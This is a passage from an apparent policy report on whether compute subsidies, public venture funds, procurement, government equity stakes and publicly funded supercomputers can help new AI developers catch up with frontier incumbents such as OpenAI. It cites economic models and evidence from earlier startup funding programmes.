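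Cheaper inputs can also have the opposite effect, because investors may refuse to fund a startup until the cost of a first serious model falls below what they can afford to lose. A modest price cut can then raise the startup's budget from nothing to hundreds of millions. We have no good measurements of which response is stronger. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending keeps rising although compute is getting cheaper, which suggests that buyers as a group respond strongly to lower prices. But spending would also rise if customers wanted more AI, and the totals don't show how entrants in particular respond.

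The derivation fails in a third way when chips are scarce. Suppose manufacturers can supply only a fixed quantity Q this year and sell it to the highest bidders. The price per chip is then the total of all buyers' budgets divided by Q. A subsidy that raises every budget by 20% raises the price by 20%, so all of the public money goes to the chip suppliers. A grant to one entrant still gets that entrant more chips, but it leaves fewer for other buyers. If the budgets total $100 billion, a $1 billion grant to an entrant with a $1 billion budget raises its share of the chips from 1% to just under 2% and raises the price by 1%.

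When chips are scarce, suppliers may keep prices below the level at which demand would match supply and choose which customers to serve, so even a well-funded entrant may be unable to buy them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that the scale of spending favours firms able to reserve scarce capacity years in advance. When suppliers ration chips this way, a government that already holds chips can help an entrant more than one that offers cash.

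Some subsidies go to the incumbent itself, in the hope that its customers will benefit. Beijing, for example, covers up to 30% of the computing expenses of firms that provide services based on large models. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, built a mathematical model of such a subsidy. One provider owns a large AI model, and two competing firms pay to adapt it with their own data, much as the legal-information companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters do with OpenAI's models. Events follow in order:

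- The provider sets one price for adapting the model and another for running it.
- Each firm decides how much data to use. More data makes a better product, but the firm's cost of preparing the data and the provider's compute cost both rise with the square of the amount.
- The firms set their own prices, and customers choose between the products.

The government pays a fraction of the provider's compute cost for adapting the model. The provider responds by charging less for this service, the firms use more data, and the products improve. Consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, rises at every subsidy rate. But the gain exceeds the public expense only if

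c_F + 2 × c_V < ĉ

where c_F measures how expensive compute is, c_V how expensive data preparation is, and ĉ is a threshold that depends on how fiercely the two firms compete. When either cost is high, each improvement in quality is too expensive to be worth the subsidy. Below the threshold, the net gain rises with the subsidy rate up to a point, then falls, and eventually becomes a loss because the firms adapt their models more than customers value.

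In this model, the subsidy raises consumer surplus when compute and data are already cheap, which weakens the case for subsidising compute because it is expensive. But the result does not bear directly on entry, because Qian and colleagues measure consumer surplus rather than the number of frontier developers, and their model has exactly one provider and two firms before and after the subsidy. They also find that the subsidy can raise the provider's profit, so a policy that increases consumer surplus can also strengthen the incumbent.

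### Reaching the frontier and staying there

Even without any subsidy, the cost of training a model to a given level falls every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They write the relationship as

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h turns an investment of i dollars into a number of operations, and f_a turns those operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so a given level of performance costs less and more companies can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements also let each company get more performance from the money it already spends, which they call the performance effect.

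"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" illustrates the two effects with three developers: a large investor that tries to advance the frontier, a secondary company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At the start, nobody can afford to train a model that performs well enough to have some useful new ability, "Capability X". The large investor can after the first improvement in efficiency, the secondary company after the second, and the individual after the third. By then the large investor and the secondary company have much better models, so all three have gained but are still in the same order.

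A subsidy lets a developer reach Capability X sooner, by an amount we can estimate from the rate at which algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the historical gains from better algorithms at two- to sixfold a year. At a fourfold annual gain, a developer with an unchanged set of chips doubles its effective compute every six months. A subsidy that doubles its number of chips therefore brings Capability X forward by about six months, and one that increases the number tenfold brings it forward by about 20 months.

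This simple version holds the three budgets constant, an assumption that Pilz and colleagues later relax. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023. When the leaders' budgets grow much faster than everyone else's, the performance gap widens even as older capabilities spread.

The effect on a fixed grant is severe. If a government gives an entrant a cluster worth a fraction r₀ of the leader's compute, and the leader's compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t years the cluster is worth

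r(t) = r₀ ÷ gᵗ

For a cluster that starts at 10% of the leader's compute, the result is:

| Leader's yearly growth | On delivery | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Threefold | 10% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Fourfold | 10% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Fourfold annual growth is fast but plausible. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. Their computing capacity probably grew faster than that, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

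At the end of 2025, 10% of OpenAI's compute was about 170,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year for two years, it would reach about 27 million, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and the entrant would need 2.7 million to keep its 10%. Anthropic's compute spending is now close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Matching a tenth of it would cost $4 billion in the first year, $16 billion in the second and $64 billion in the third if the fourfold growth continued. Growth will have to slow at some point, though a government cannot know when, and a cluster delivered after that would keep its relative size for much longer.

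We can also express the decay as time. Suppose algorithms improve fourfold a year for everyone, and the leader's stock of chips also grows fourfold a year while the entrant's stays fixed. The leader's effective compute then grows sixteenfold a year and the entrant's fourfold. An entrant that starts with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is ten months behind. After two years it is 22 months behind, so it loses about six months every year. If the leader keeps some of its better algorithms secret, as frontier developers increasingly do, the entrant falls behind faster.

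This calculation is too pessimistic about companies that follow closely behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, although their developers have far less compute than OpenAI or Google. These developers can skip many failed experiments and also learn from other models' answers. The calculation probably applies better to an entrant that has to make its own discoveries to get ahead.

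### Whether a smaller share of compute matters in the end

An entrant with 0.6% of the leader's compute might still do well if extra compute eventually stopped making much difference. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this will happen. It compares a developer whose budget grows exponentially with a "meek" one whose budget stays the same. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The standard measure of a language model's errors in predicting text falls more and more slowly as compute increases, so both developers eventually have few avoidable errors left and the difference between them almost disappears.

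Cheaper inputs can take years to start narrowing the gap between two developers. Consider a case in which both start level and better algorithms and chips together raise each developer's effective compute fourfold a year. If one of them also increases its spending fourfold a year, the gap in errors under a standard scaling law grows for a little over three years before it begins to shrink. An entrant may run out of money before then.

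The result also depends on what one measures. In a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that developers converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test with a maximum score of 100%, as long as more compute never lowers the score. On a measure without a limit, the outcome depends on how fast the score grows with compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, the richer developer's lead grows forever. Under a mild condition on how steadily the score grows, the gap closes only if the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, a function that grows extremely slowly.

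The same ability can look bounded or unbounded depending on what customers want from it. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so once the success rate is near 100%, a better model is hardly worth paying for. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, so each improvement is valuable because there is always a longer task. Even reliability can be unbounded. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score, but it removes 90% of the errors, which matters a great deal to someone who runs the model millions of times.

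Pilz and colleagues add that in financial trading or a lawsuit, the better model may win everything, so customers will pay for the best one however small its advantage. They also warn that a leading developer can keep its customers after losing its technical lead if its model is already built into the software those customers use.

Entrants therefore have the best prospects where customers don't need the most capable model. For tasks such as transcribing meetings or sorting customer complaints, efficiency gains will bring in more suppliers even without subsidies, which mostly speed this up. For research, or for agents that run long projects alone, customers have reason to keep paying for the most capable model, and these are also the uses for which frontier developers are spending so much. To keep an entrant in that market, a government would have to increase its support as fast as the leaders'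 budgets grow, unless the entrant had enough customers to do without it.

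## Public funding for AI startups

Money given only to entrants can raise their share of compute, which a general price cut cannot do. Several governments now fund AI startups, mostly to build up a domestic industry. The results of earlier startup funding, which goes back decades, give some idea of what such money achieves.

### What the state pays and what it gets back

Governments pay startups in four main ways, which divide the risk differently:

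| Form of support | If the startup fails | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The state loses the whole grant | The state gets tax revenue but no direct return |
| Venture capital (buying shares) | The state loses its investment, as private shareholders do | The state's shares rise in value |
| Loan or guarantee | The state loses whatever it cannot recover from the company's assets | The state gets interest or a fee |
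| Procurement (buying products) | The state may have paid for something that doesn't work | The state gets a useful product, and the startup gets a customer |

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme is the largest American grant scheme for high-tech startups and paid out about $2.5 billion in 2017. The government takes no shares or intellectual property in return (Howell, 2019, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*).

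Lending leaves the state with most of the risk and little of the gain. In 2009 the US government backed a $535 million loan to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, whose bankruptcy became the standard example of a failed public investment, as Varney (2026) recounts in *When Uncle Sam Turns Venture Capitalist, What Could Go Wrong?* The government also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid early, so the government earned some interest but no share of the company's later growth. If it had bought shares in both companies instead, it would still have lost money on Solyndra but would have gained from Tesla's growth.

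Procurement is the only one of the four that gives a startup revenue from a customer. This is relevant to AI, where a new developer may find it easier to get compute than customers, as xAI apparently did.

### Current programmes and their size

Britain's main scheme is Sovereign AI, a £500 million government venture fund. It buys stakes of £1 million to £10 million in young AI companies and offers them fast visas and free time on public supercomputers. In April 2026 the government announced the fund's first investment, in the AI infrastructure startup Callosum. In November the fund joined private investors in a $70 million round for Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) also reports that the government has added £140 million to the fund.

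Sovereign AI's strategy, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), favours fields where Britain is already strong over trying to match the frontier developers, and it rules out "outspending larger economies". Its priorities include foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on, but Sovereign AI is looking for new designs that do not need a hyperscaler's budget.

The same unit runs a procurement scheme worth up to £180 million for startups and other small companies registered in Britain. Companies bid to solve problems that the government sets, and Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four so far: productivity in the health service, military AI, more efficient use of compute, and the safe use of AI agents. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) acknowledges that small companies often lose public contracts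 because they lack the turnover, cash reserves or track record of larger ones. The scheme therefore allows payment in advance. The scheme is only a small part of the British state's spending on technology, and American companies still dominate government AI contracts, according to Dina's *UK tech chief wants pension funds to back AI startups* (2026).

The European Union plans to make larger investments through its €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which the private investment firm EQT will run. The fund is to buy stakes of €100 million or more in companies in AI and other advanced technologies that have outgrown early-stage funding.

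South Korea has the biggest budget of the three. Its National Growth Fund, launched in December 2025, is to provide 150 trillion won over five years, half from state-guaranteed bonds and half from private finance. The government has set aside about 30 trillion won (roughly $20 billion) of this for AI. The fund buys shares, finances infrastructure and makes low-interest loans. Large companies can also apply, so startups will get only part of the money.

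OpenAI is expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. The table compares that with each scheme's total budget, at late-2025 exchange rates.

| Programme | Total budget | Time OpenAI takes to spend as much on compute |
|---|---|---|
| One UK investment at the upper limit | £10 million | 2.4 hours |
| UK procurement scheme | £180 million | 2 days |
| UK Sovereign AI fund, with the added money | £640 million | 6 days |
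| Scaleup Europe Fund | €5 billion | 6 weeks |
| AI share of South Korea's fund | 30 trillion won | 5 months |

Most of these budgets have to last several years and cover many companies. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a £10 million investment spent entirely on compute would buy about 13% of the hypothetical training run described earlier. A €100 million investment would just about pay for the whole run, but not for the research needed to make it worthwhile.

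### Evidence from earlier startup funding

Funded startups often do better than unfunded ones, but that may be because officials try to pick the best applicants. Howell avoided this problem by using records from the US Department of Energy's part of SBIR. Officials there rank the applicants in each competition, on average eleven companies for one or two awards, without knowing how many will win. A separate office sets the cut-off. A company just above the cut-off should therefore be very similar to one just below it, so we can attribute later differences between them to the grant.

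Howell studied more than 4,500 companies that applied for grants between 1995 and 2013. The first grant, of up to $150,000, raised companies' employment by about 19%, their revenue by about 15%, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250%. Howell (2014) also found, in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, that a grant raised the probability of later venture capital from 10% to 19%.

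Winners of the first grant could apply for a second of up to $1 million. The second grant doubled their citation-weighted patents, a much smaller effect per dollar than the first grant's, and had no detectable effect on employment, revenue or wages. Howell compared winners with losers because there were too few applicants for a comparison at the cut-off. That method should make the grant look better than it was, because the winners were probably stronger companies to begin with. But with so few applicants, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

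*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) concluded that small grants helped companies because they paid for prototypes, and largely ruled out the explanation that they signalled a company's quality to investors. The effects were stronger for companies that had trouble raising money elsewhere. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* summarises Howell's advice as giving many one-off grants to small, young firms rather than a few large grants to the same firms over many years. A similar cut-off study of a European Union scheme, *The causal effects of R&D grants* (2024), found comparable returns and more new companies in the same regions and industries.

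The evidence on public venture capital is less clear. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) followed 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. It counted a company as successful if it went public or was acquired, unless the known price was below what investors had put in. About 18.9% of companies with some government-sponsored money succeeded, compared with 15.3% of those with only private money.

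After adjusting for country, industry and year, Brander and colleagues found that companies did better than privately funded ones when government-sponsored funds supplied a modest part of their money, and worse when those funds supplied most of it. They found the same pattern when they used differences in how much public venture capital was available in each country and year to check whether public funds had simply picked better companies.

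Funding that was mostly public performed poorly mainly in years when private venture capital was plentiful, as it now is for AI. Funding with a small public share performed well only when the public money came through private funds that the government supported, not through funds it owned. Britain's fund invests alongside private investors, which fits the first finding, but it is state-owned and picks companies itself. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which has a private manager, is closer to the successful model.

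Economists also disagree about whether public money displaces private money. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008), an early study of Canada, found signs that it did. But in the published version of their international study, Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) found that companies with both kinds of funding raised more in total, and that countries with more public venture capital also had more venture capital per company. They concluded that public money mostly adds to private money and that the extra investment largely explains the higher success rate.

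In *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009), the best-known critique of these programmes, Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School blamed many failures on bad design and political pressure. Some schemes spread too little money over too many companies to make a difference, while others spent so much that they drove out private investors. But he praised Israel's Yozma programme of the 1990s, which put about $100 million mostly into privately run funds and let their investors buy out the state's share cheaply if the funds did well.

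In Varney's article, the University of Chicago economist Steven Kaplan argues that governments have worse information than private investors, face political pressure and do not pay their staff for good results. Varney's main example is the battery recycler Ascend Elements, whose bankruptcy in 2026 cost US taxpayers nearly $320 million. One failure is weak evidence about a whole programme, since private venture funds also lose money on many of their investments. But it does show how much a government can lose on one decision when grants are that large.

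### How much of this applies to AI

The evidence on small grants applies best to research that is cheap to test. At $2.50 per chip-hour, an AI startup can rent about 80 H100s for a month with $150,000. That is enough to try a new training method on a small model, much as an energy startup might build a prototype. If the method works, the AI startup can show investors the result.

No study has measured what public funding does at the scale of frontier AI development, so the existing evidence doesn't show that a much larger grant would produce a frontier developer. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than 300,000 times the first grant in Howell's study, and even the second grant is tiny by comparison. Brander and colleagues excluded every company that had raised more than $1 billion, which rules out companies as large as today's frontier developers.

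AI startups that want to reach the frontier also need far more money after a grant than the energy startups in Howell's data, which could raise their next few million dollars from many venture funds. They eventually need billions, and relatively few investors have that much. Some are sovereign wealth funds and large financial firms, but others are the hyperscalers and Nvidia. A grant that makes a startup more attractive to private investors may therefore lead it to raise money from an incumbent.

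An outcome that these studies count as a success can also increase concentration. Brander and colleagues count a profitable sale as a success, even if the buyer is an incumbent. According to Narayan's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), British officials will judge their fund by whether it keeps important AI companies in Britain and attracts private capital. A fund could do well on both measures without adding an independent frontier developer.

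### How public money can end up with incumbents

Public funding for AI startups reaches large technology companies most directly through the startups' cloud bills. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that hardware accounts for half to two thirds of the cost of frontier development. If the same is true of an entrant, £5 million to £6.7 million of a £10 million investment goes on compute, usually bought from a hyperscaler. *The real winners of the AI Race*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, covers the twelve most valuable generative-AI startups around the middle of 2025. It reports that ten relied on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for infrastructure, nine sold their models through those companies' platforms, and eleven used Nvidia chips.

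Renting chips to a startup does not by itself give a cloud company control over it, because the startup can change suppliers and use free public compute to reduce its bill. The startup becomes more dependent when the cloud company also invests in it. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue or profit, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The developers also had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services.

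An investment on such terms is partly a discount on future compute. If a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer must spend $700 million of it on that company's cloud, the $700 million returns to the investor as sales. The cloud company bears the cost of supplying the service but keeps its stake. The FTC staff warned that these partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, make switching clouds more expensive, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers' technology and business. The staff did not claim that the partnerships broke the law.

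France supported Mistral as an alternative to American technology firms, but the company ended up helping one of them sell cloud services. The state investment bank Bpifrance took part in Mistral's first funding round in 2023. Microsoft invested the following year, and SOMO found that the deal included a commitment to use Microsoft's cloud and possible cooperation on AI for European public services. The investment was small, and Mistral remained independent.

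A startup can negotiate looser terms once it has more bargaining power. Microsoft was originally OpenAI's only cloud provider, then kept only a right to match other offers, which it gave up in October 2025. A young company with a £10 million public investment has much less bargaining power than OpenAI.

An incumbent can also buy the company itself. Sovereign AI names DeepMind as one of Britain's great successes, but Google has owned it since 2014. Incumbents can get a startup's staff and technology without buying the company. Amazon hired most of the staff of the American startup Adept and paid for rights to its technology, much as Microsoft did with Inflection AI.

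SOMO concludes that state support for national AI companies will probably strengthen the large technology firms unless governments first break these ties. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because a startup that rents computing power from Amazon can still take customers from OpenAI, and it might not exist without public support. But such a startup adds more to competition between models than to competition in cloud services, where incumbents gain from its growth.

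### Conditions on sale, ownership and licensing

Governments could attach conditions to this funding. They could require approval before the startup is sold, limit how much of it a cloud company may own, or demand repayment if it moves abroad. They could also forbid exclusive contracts with a cloud provider, or require the startup to license publicly funded technology to other companies.

Such conditions make startups less valuable to venture investors, many of whom expect to be paid through a sale. Suppose a startup has a 10% chance of a stock-market listing at £500 million and a 20% chance of a sale to a large technology company at £200 million. Together these are worth £90 million on average. If a condition rules out that buyer and the next one would pay only £100 million, the average falls to £70 million. The startup can then raise less money for the same number of shares, and the most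 promising founders may turn down the public money.

A condition on sales also doesn't apply when a company hires a startup's staff and licenses its technology. To cover that case, a government could demand repayment if most of the technical staff moved to the same employer within, say, a year. Stopping people from changing jobs would still be difficult, and most governments would not want to.

Israel has some of the strictest conditions on research grants. Companies that accept grants from the Israel Innovation Authority need its permission to transfer the resulting know-how abroad and may have to repay up to six times the grant plus interest. These conditions protect the national economy more than competition, since an incumbent can still buy the company and keep its research in Israel.

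Britain's published terms are much looser. Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* noted in April 2026 that the terms Sovereign AI would seek were unclear, although other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country. Sovereign AI's strategy, published in May, offers market terms and sets no limit on later sales or on who may own the company, though individual contracts could. In Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a member of the House of Lords asked how Britain would keep successful startups, and the minister pointed to public compute, procurement and "AI growth zones" but did not mention any condition on sale. Companies in the procurement scheme also keep their intellectual property and can sell it freely.

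Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies, whether or not the companies have received public money. But ministers can use this power only to protect national security, so it would not stop a takeover that merely made the market more concentrated.

SBIR comes closer to an ownership rule, since only companies with fewer than 500 employees and at least 51% American ownership can apply. These limits keep incumbents from receiving grants directly, but an incumbent can still buy a company after it has been funded. None of these programmes has conditions designed to keep funded AI companies independent of the frontier incumbents.

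### US government stakes in the leading companies

In 2026 the American debate turned to public ownership of the established AI companies. White House officials had been discussing a plan for OpenAI to donate shares to the government, which might distribute the profits to households as dividends. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reports that President Trump confirmed the talks in June. OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Hof (2026), in *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly suggested a 5% stake by July, but doubts that it will happen.

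The government had already taken a stake in Intel and, in May 2026, agreed to give nine quantum-computing companies about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares. The companies in those deals received public money, but a donated stake gives OpenAI none, so any advantage to OpenAI would have to come from how the government treats it afterwards.

Hof objects that the government would own part of a company it also regulates. Suppose it held 5% of a company worth $1 trillion. If a new competitor reduced that company's value by 10%, the government would lose $5 billion, several times the budget of Britain's AI fund. Officials would have a financial reason to favour the company in public contracts, approve its mergers or spare it costly rules. Investors might also lend to the company at lower interest rates because they expected the state to rescue it in a crisis. A new competitor without a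 government shareholder would have none of these advantages.

A government with stakes in every leading AI company would have no financial reason to favour one over another, but it would still have reason to favour them all over newcomers. A price war between OpenAI and Anthropic would also reduce the value of both holdings. Economists have debated for years whether airlines compete less when the same large investment funds own shares in them, and a government fund would raise the same concern.

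Public ownership could also restrain incumbents if it came with enough control. With more than half the votes, a government could appoint directors and have the company license its models to competitors, sell spare compute to entrants at cost, or delay a dangerous release. A small stake can carry similar powers if the company agrees to them. In 2025 the US government obtained a single "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. Without such an agreement, a 5% stake in OpenAI would give the government little control.

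Dividends would address a different concern, that a few companies and their shareholders will keep most of the profits from AI. Dividends would distribute some of that money to households without changing the number of frontier developers. If households came to rely on the payments, voters, like shareholders, would have a reason to oppose measures that cut the incumbents' profits.

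## Publicly funded computing power

AI startups spend much of the public money they receive on compute, often from a hyperscaler. A government can instead supply the compute directly. States ran supercomputers for weather forecasting, nuclear weapons research and physics for decades before AI companies wanted to use them, and university scientists are still the main users of most public machines. Newer programmes also admit startups but have kept many of the rules that suited scientists.

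### Buying machines, renting them or paying users' bills

A government can provide computing power by buying a machine, renting capacity from cloud companies and passing it on, or giving users vouchers towards their own cloud bills. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) found that most programmes mix these methods. The study was written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the social effects of AI, and draws on interviews with more than 20 officials and experts.

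Owning chips is cheaper than renting them if they stay busy. Suppose each H100 costs $50,000 to install, including its share of the servers, network and building. If users keep it busy 80% of the time for five years, it supplies about 35,000 chip-hours at a hardware cost of $1.43 each. Electricity and staff might bring the total to about $2, compared with a rental price of $2.50. At 40% use, the hardware alone would cost $2.85 per chip-hour.

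Chips also become outdated quickly. According to the AI Now Institute, John Etchemendy, who helped draft the American proposal for a national research cloud, argued in 2021 that a public supercomputer centre would be "obsolete within a few years". If the government in the example replaced its chips after three years, the hardware would cost $2.38 per chip-hour, making owning more expensive than renting. An owner can also choose the wrong hardware. Britain's ARCHER2 supercomputer has only general-purpose processors, which are good for simulations but poorly suited to AI research.

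Renting lets a government start sooner and change chips more easily, though it owns nothing when the contract ends. Vouchers let the user choose the chips. Some Chinese cities use them to cut the compute bills of AI startups and researchers by 40 to 50%. But when chips are scarce, vouchers have the same weakness as cash grants, while a government that owns a machine can decide who uses it.

### Who gets the time, and on what terms

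Programmes choose their users by nationality, legal status, size or scientific merit. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, reserves half its capacity for researchers based in the EU and lets member states allocate the rest. Saudi Arabia subsidises compute only for startups registered there. Davies and Vipra warn that the benefits can keep going to a small group who already know how to use public machines, whatever the official rules. Many newcomers also need help with software and networking before they can use more than a few chips.

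Most research programmes don't charge for computing time, so they ration it in other ways. Typically, applicants describe a project, experts score the proposals, and the winners get a fixed number of chip-hours. This works well for an academic study with a clear end, but less well for an AI company, which wants chips on demand and may change its plans every week. A frontier developer would also need most of a large machine for months, so a committee that approved its request would have to turn away hundreds of smaller projects.

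Many programmes ask users to publish their results or release their work under an open licence. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that companies could take part in EuroHPC free of charge if they committed to publishing. This gives the public a return on its money, but incumbents can read the results too, so an entrant that hopes to build a business on a better training method would be giving it away. Davies and Vipra suggest that users should publish findings and share trained models but remain free to sell products based on them. They found that few programmes ask for a share of users' profits or equity.

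### The main programmes in late 2026

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Researchers, teachers and some small businesses apply for time on government supercomputers, or for cloud credits and other services that companies donate. Its pilot began with $30 million of federal money and $80 million in private contributions. NSF counts over 800 research projects since 2024 and more than 25 private-sector partners.

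In September 2026 NSF began setting up an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting service. A bill to establish NAIRR in law is pending, having entered the Senate on 29 April, according to the American Institute of Physics page *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In August NSF also announced a $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs.

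The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, a larger American effort to use AI in science. President Trump's order of November 2025 directed the department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI experiments, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that more than 15 agencies will contribute. The department received more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, and had funded 297 by October, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026).

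Even the larger Genesis grants are small by the standards of AI developers. The second-phase awards announced in October total $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). That averages about $13 million for each of the twelve projects, which would cover an eighth of the cost of the hypothetical three-month training run described earlier.

Britain's AI Research Resource combines state-funded machines with rented cloud capacity. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises over £1 billion to expand it from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030, and guarantees access for the Sovereign AI Unit and the government's AI Security Institute. An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the number of chips needed to reach it depends on how precise the operations are. An H100 can do almost 4 × 10¹⁵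 operations per second at its lowest precision, so 21 exaFLOPS is about 5,300 H100s, close to the roughly 5,400 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, the resource's main machine.

Startups asked for far more computing time than the resource could supply. In three months they submitted over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Running continuously, 5,300 H100s would take almost a year and a half to provide that. The fund responded in June 2026 by doubling the compute available to the startups it supports. The requests probably exaggerate demand, since applicants have little reason to ask for less when the time is free. Even so, they average about 335,000 chip-hours each, enough to run 150 chips for three months, which is plenty for testing an idea but far too little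 for frontier training.

The EU and its member states jointly fund EuroHPC, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its AI factories combine supercomputers with staff who help startups and researchers use them. Nagar and Eaves describe plans for nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the computing power of an H100. The planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 advanced chips each, and private companies would help pay for them.

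India first planned to build a single cluster of 10,000 chips with private partners, then decided to subsidise the use of chips in private data centres instead. It budgeted about 45.7 billion rupees (roughly £420 million) over five years. By late 2025, it had arranged access to about 38,000 chips of various types, at an average price of about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour. Davies and Vipra found that the entry conditions favoured large, established cloud providers.

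### How large the programmes are

The table compares these programmes with OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. It also includes Solstice, a supercomputer that Nvidia is helping to build for the Energy Department at Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100.

| Programme or machine | H100-equivalents | Relative to OpenAI | Source of the estimate |
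|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR pilot, 2025 | about 5,000 | 0.3% | Nagar and Eaves |
| UK AI Research Resource, 2025 | about 5,300 | 0.3% | Converted from exaFLOPS given by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| UK AI Research Resource, 2030 target | about 106,000 | 6% | Same conversion |
| JUPITER (EU) | about 24,000 | 1.4% | Number of chips |
| One EU gigafactory, planned | 100,000–250,000 | 6–14% | Planned number of chips; the upper figure assumes Blackwells |
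| India's subsidised chips, late 2025 | roughly 38,000 | 2% | Indian government's count, with each chip counted as one H100 |
| Solstice (US), under construction | about 250,000 | 14% | Planned number of chips |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 100% | Epoch AI |

The comparison overstates the planned machines' relative size, because OpenAI will have much more compute by the time they open. Britain's twentyfold expansion over five years is growth of about 82% a year, while OpenAI's compute has recently been tripling each year. The American and Indian chips are also spread over many sites, so no single user could train one large model on all of them.

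The time a machine needs for a training run is

time = C ÷ (n × R × u)

where C is the number of operations, n the number of H100-equivalents, R the peak speed of one H100 and u the fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice. As before, take R as 10¹⁵ operations per second and u as 40%. Epoch AI estimated C at about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so 10²⁷ is a reasonable guess for a frontier run in late 2026.

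On these assumptions, Solstice would need about 116 days for the run and JUPITER about 3.3 years, while all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could finish it in 17 days. A run four times as large would take four times as long on each. JUPITER could finish the smaller hypothetical run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations in about ten weeks.

Solstice, the largest public machine, could therefore complete a frontier training run, but the run would need the whole machine for about four months. The research before the run would need computing power too. If final runs take only a tenth of research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the whole effort would occupy Solstice for about three years. An entrant that copied known methods would need less, but the Energy Department is building Solstice for science and has given no sign that it would lend the whole machine to one company.

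### The criticism that incumbents gain most

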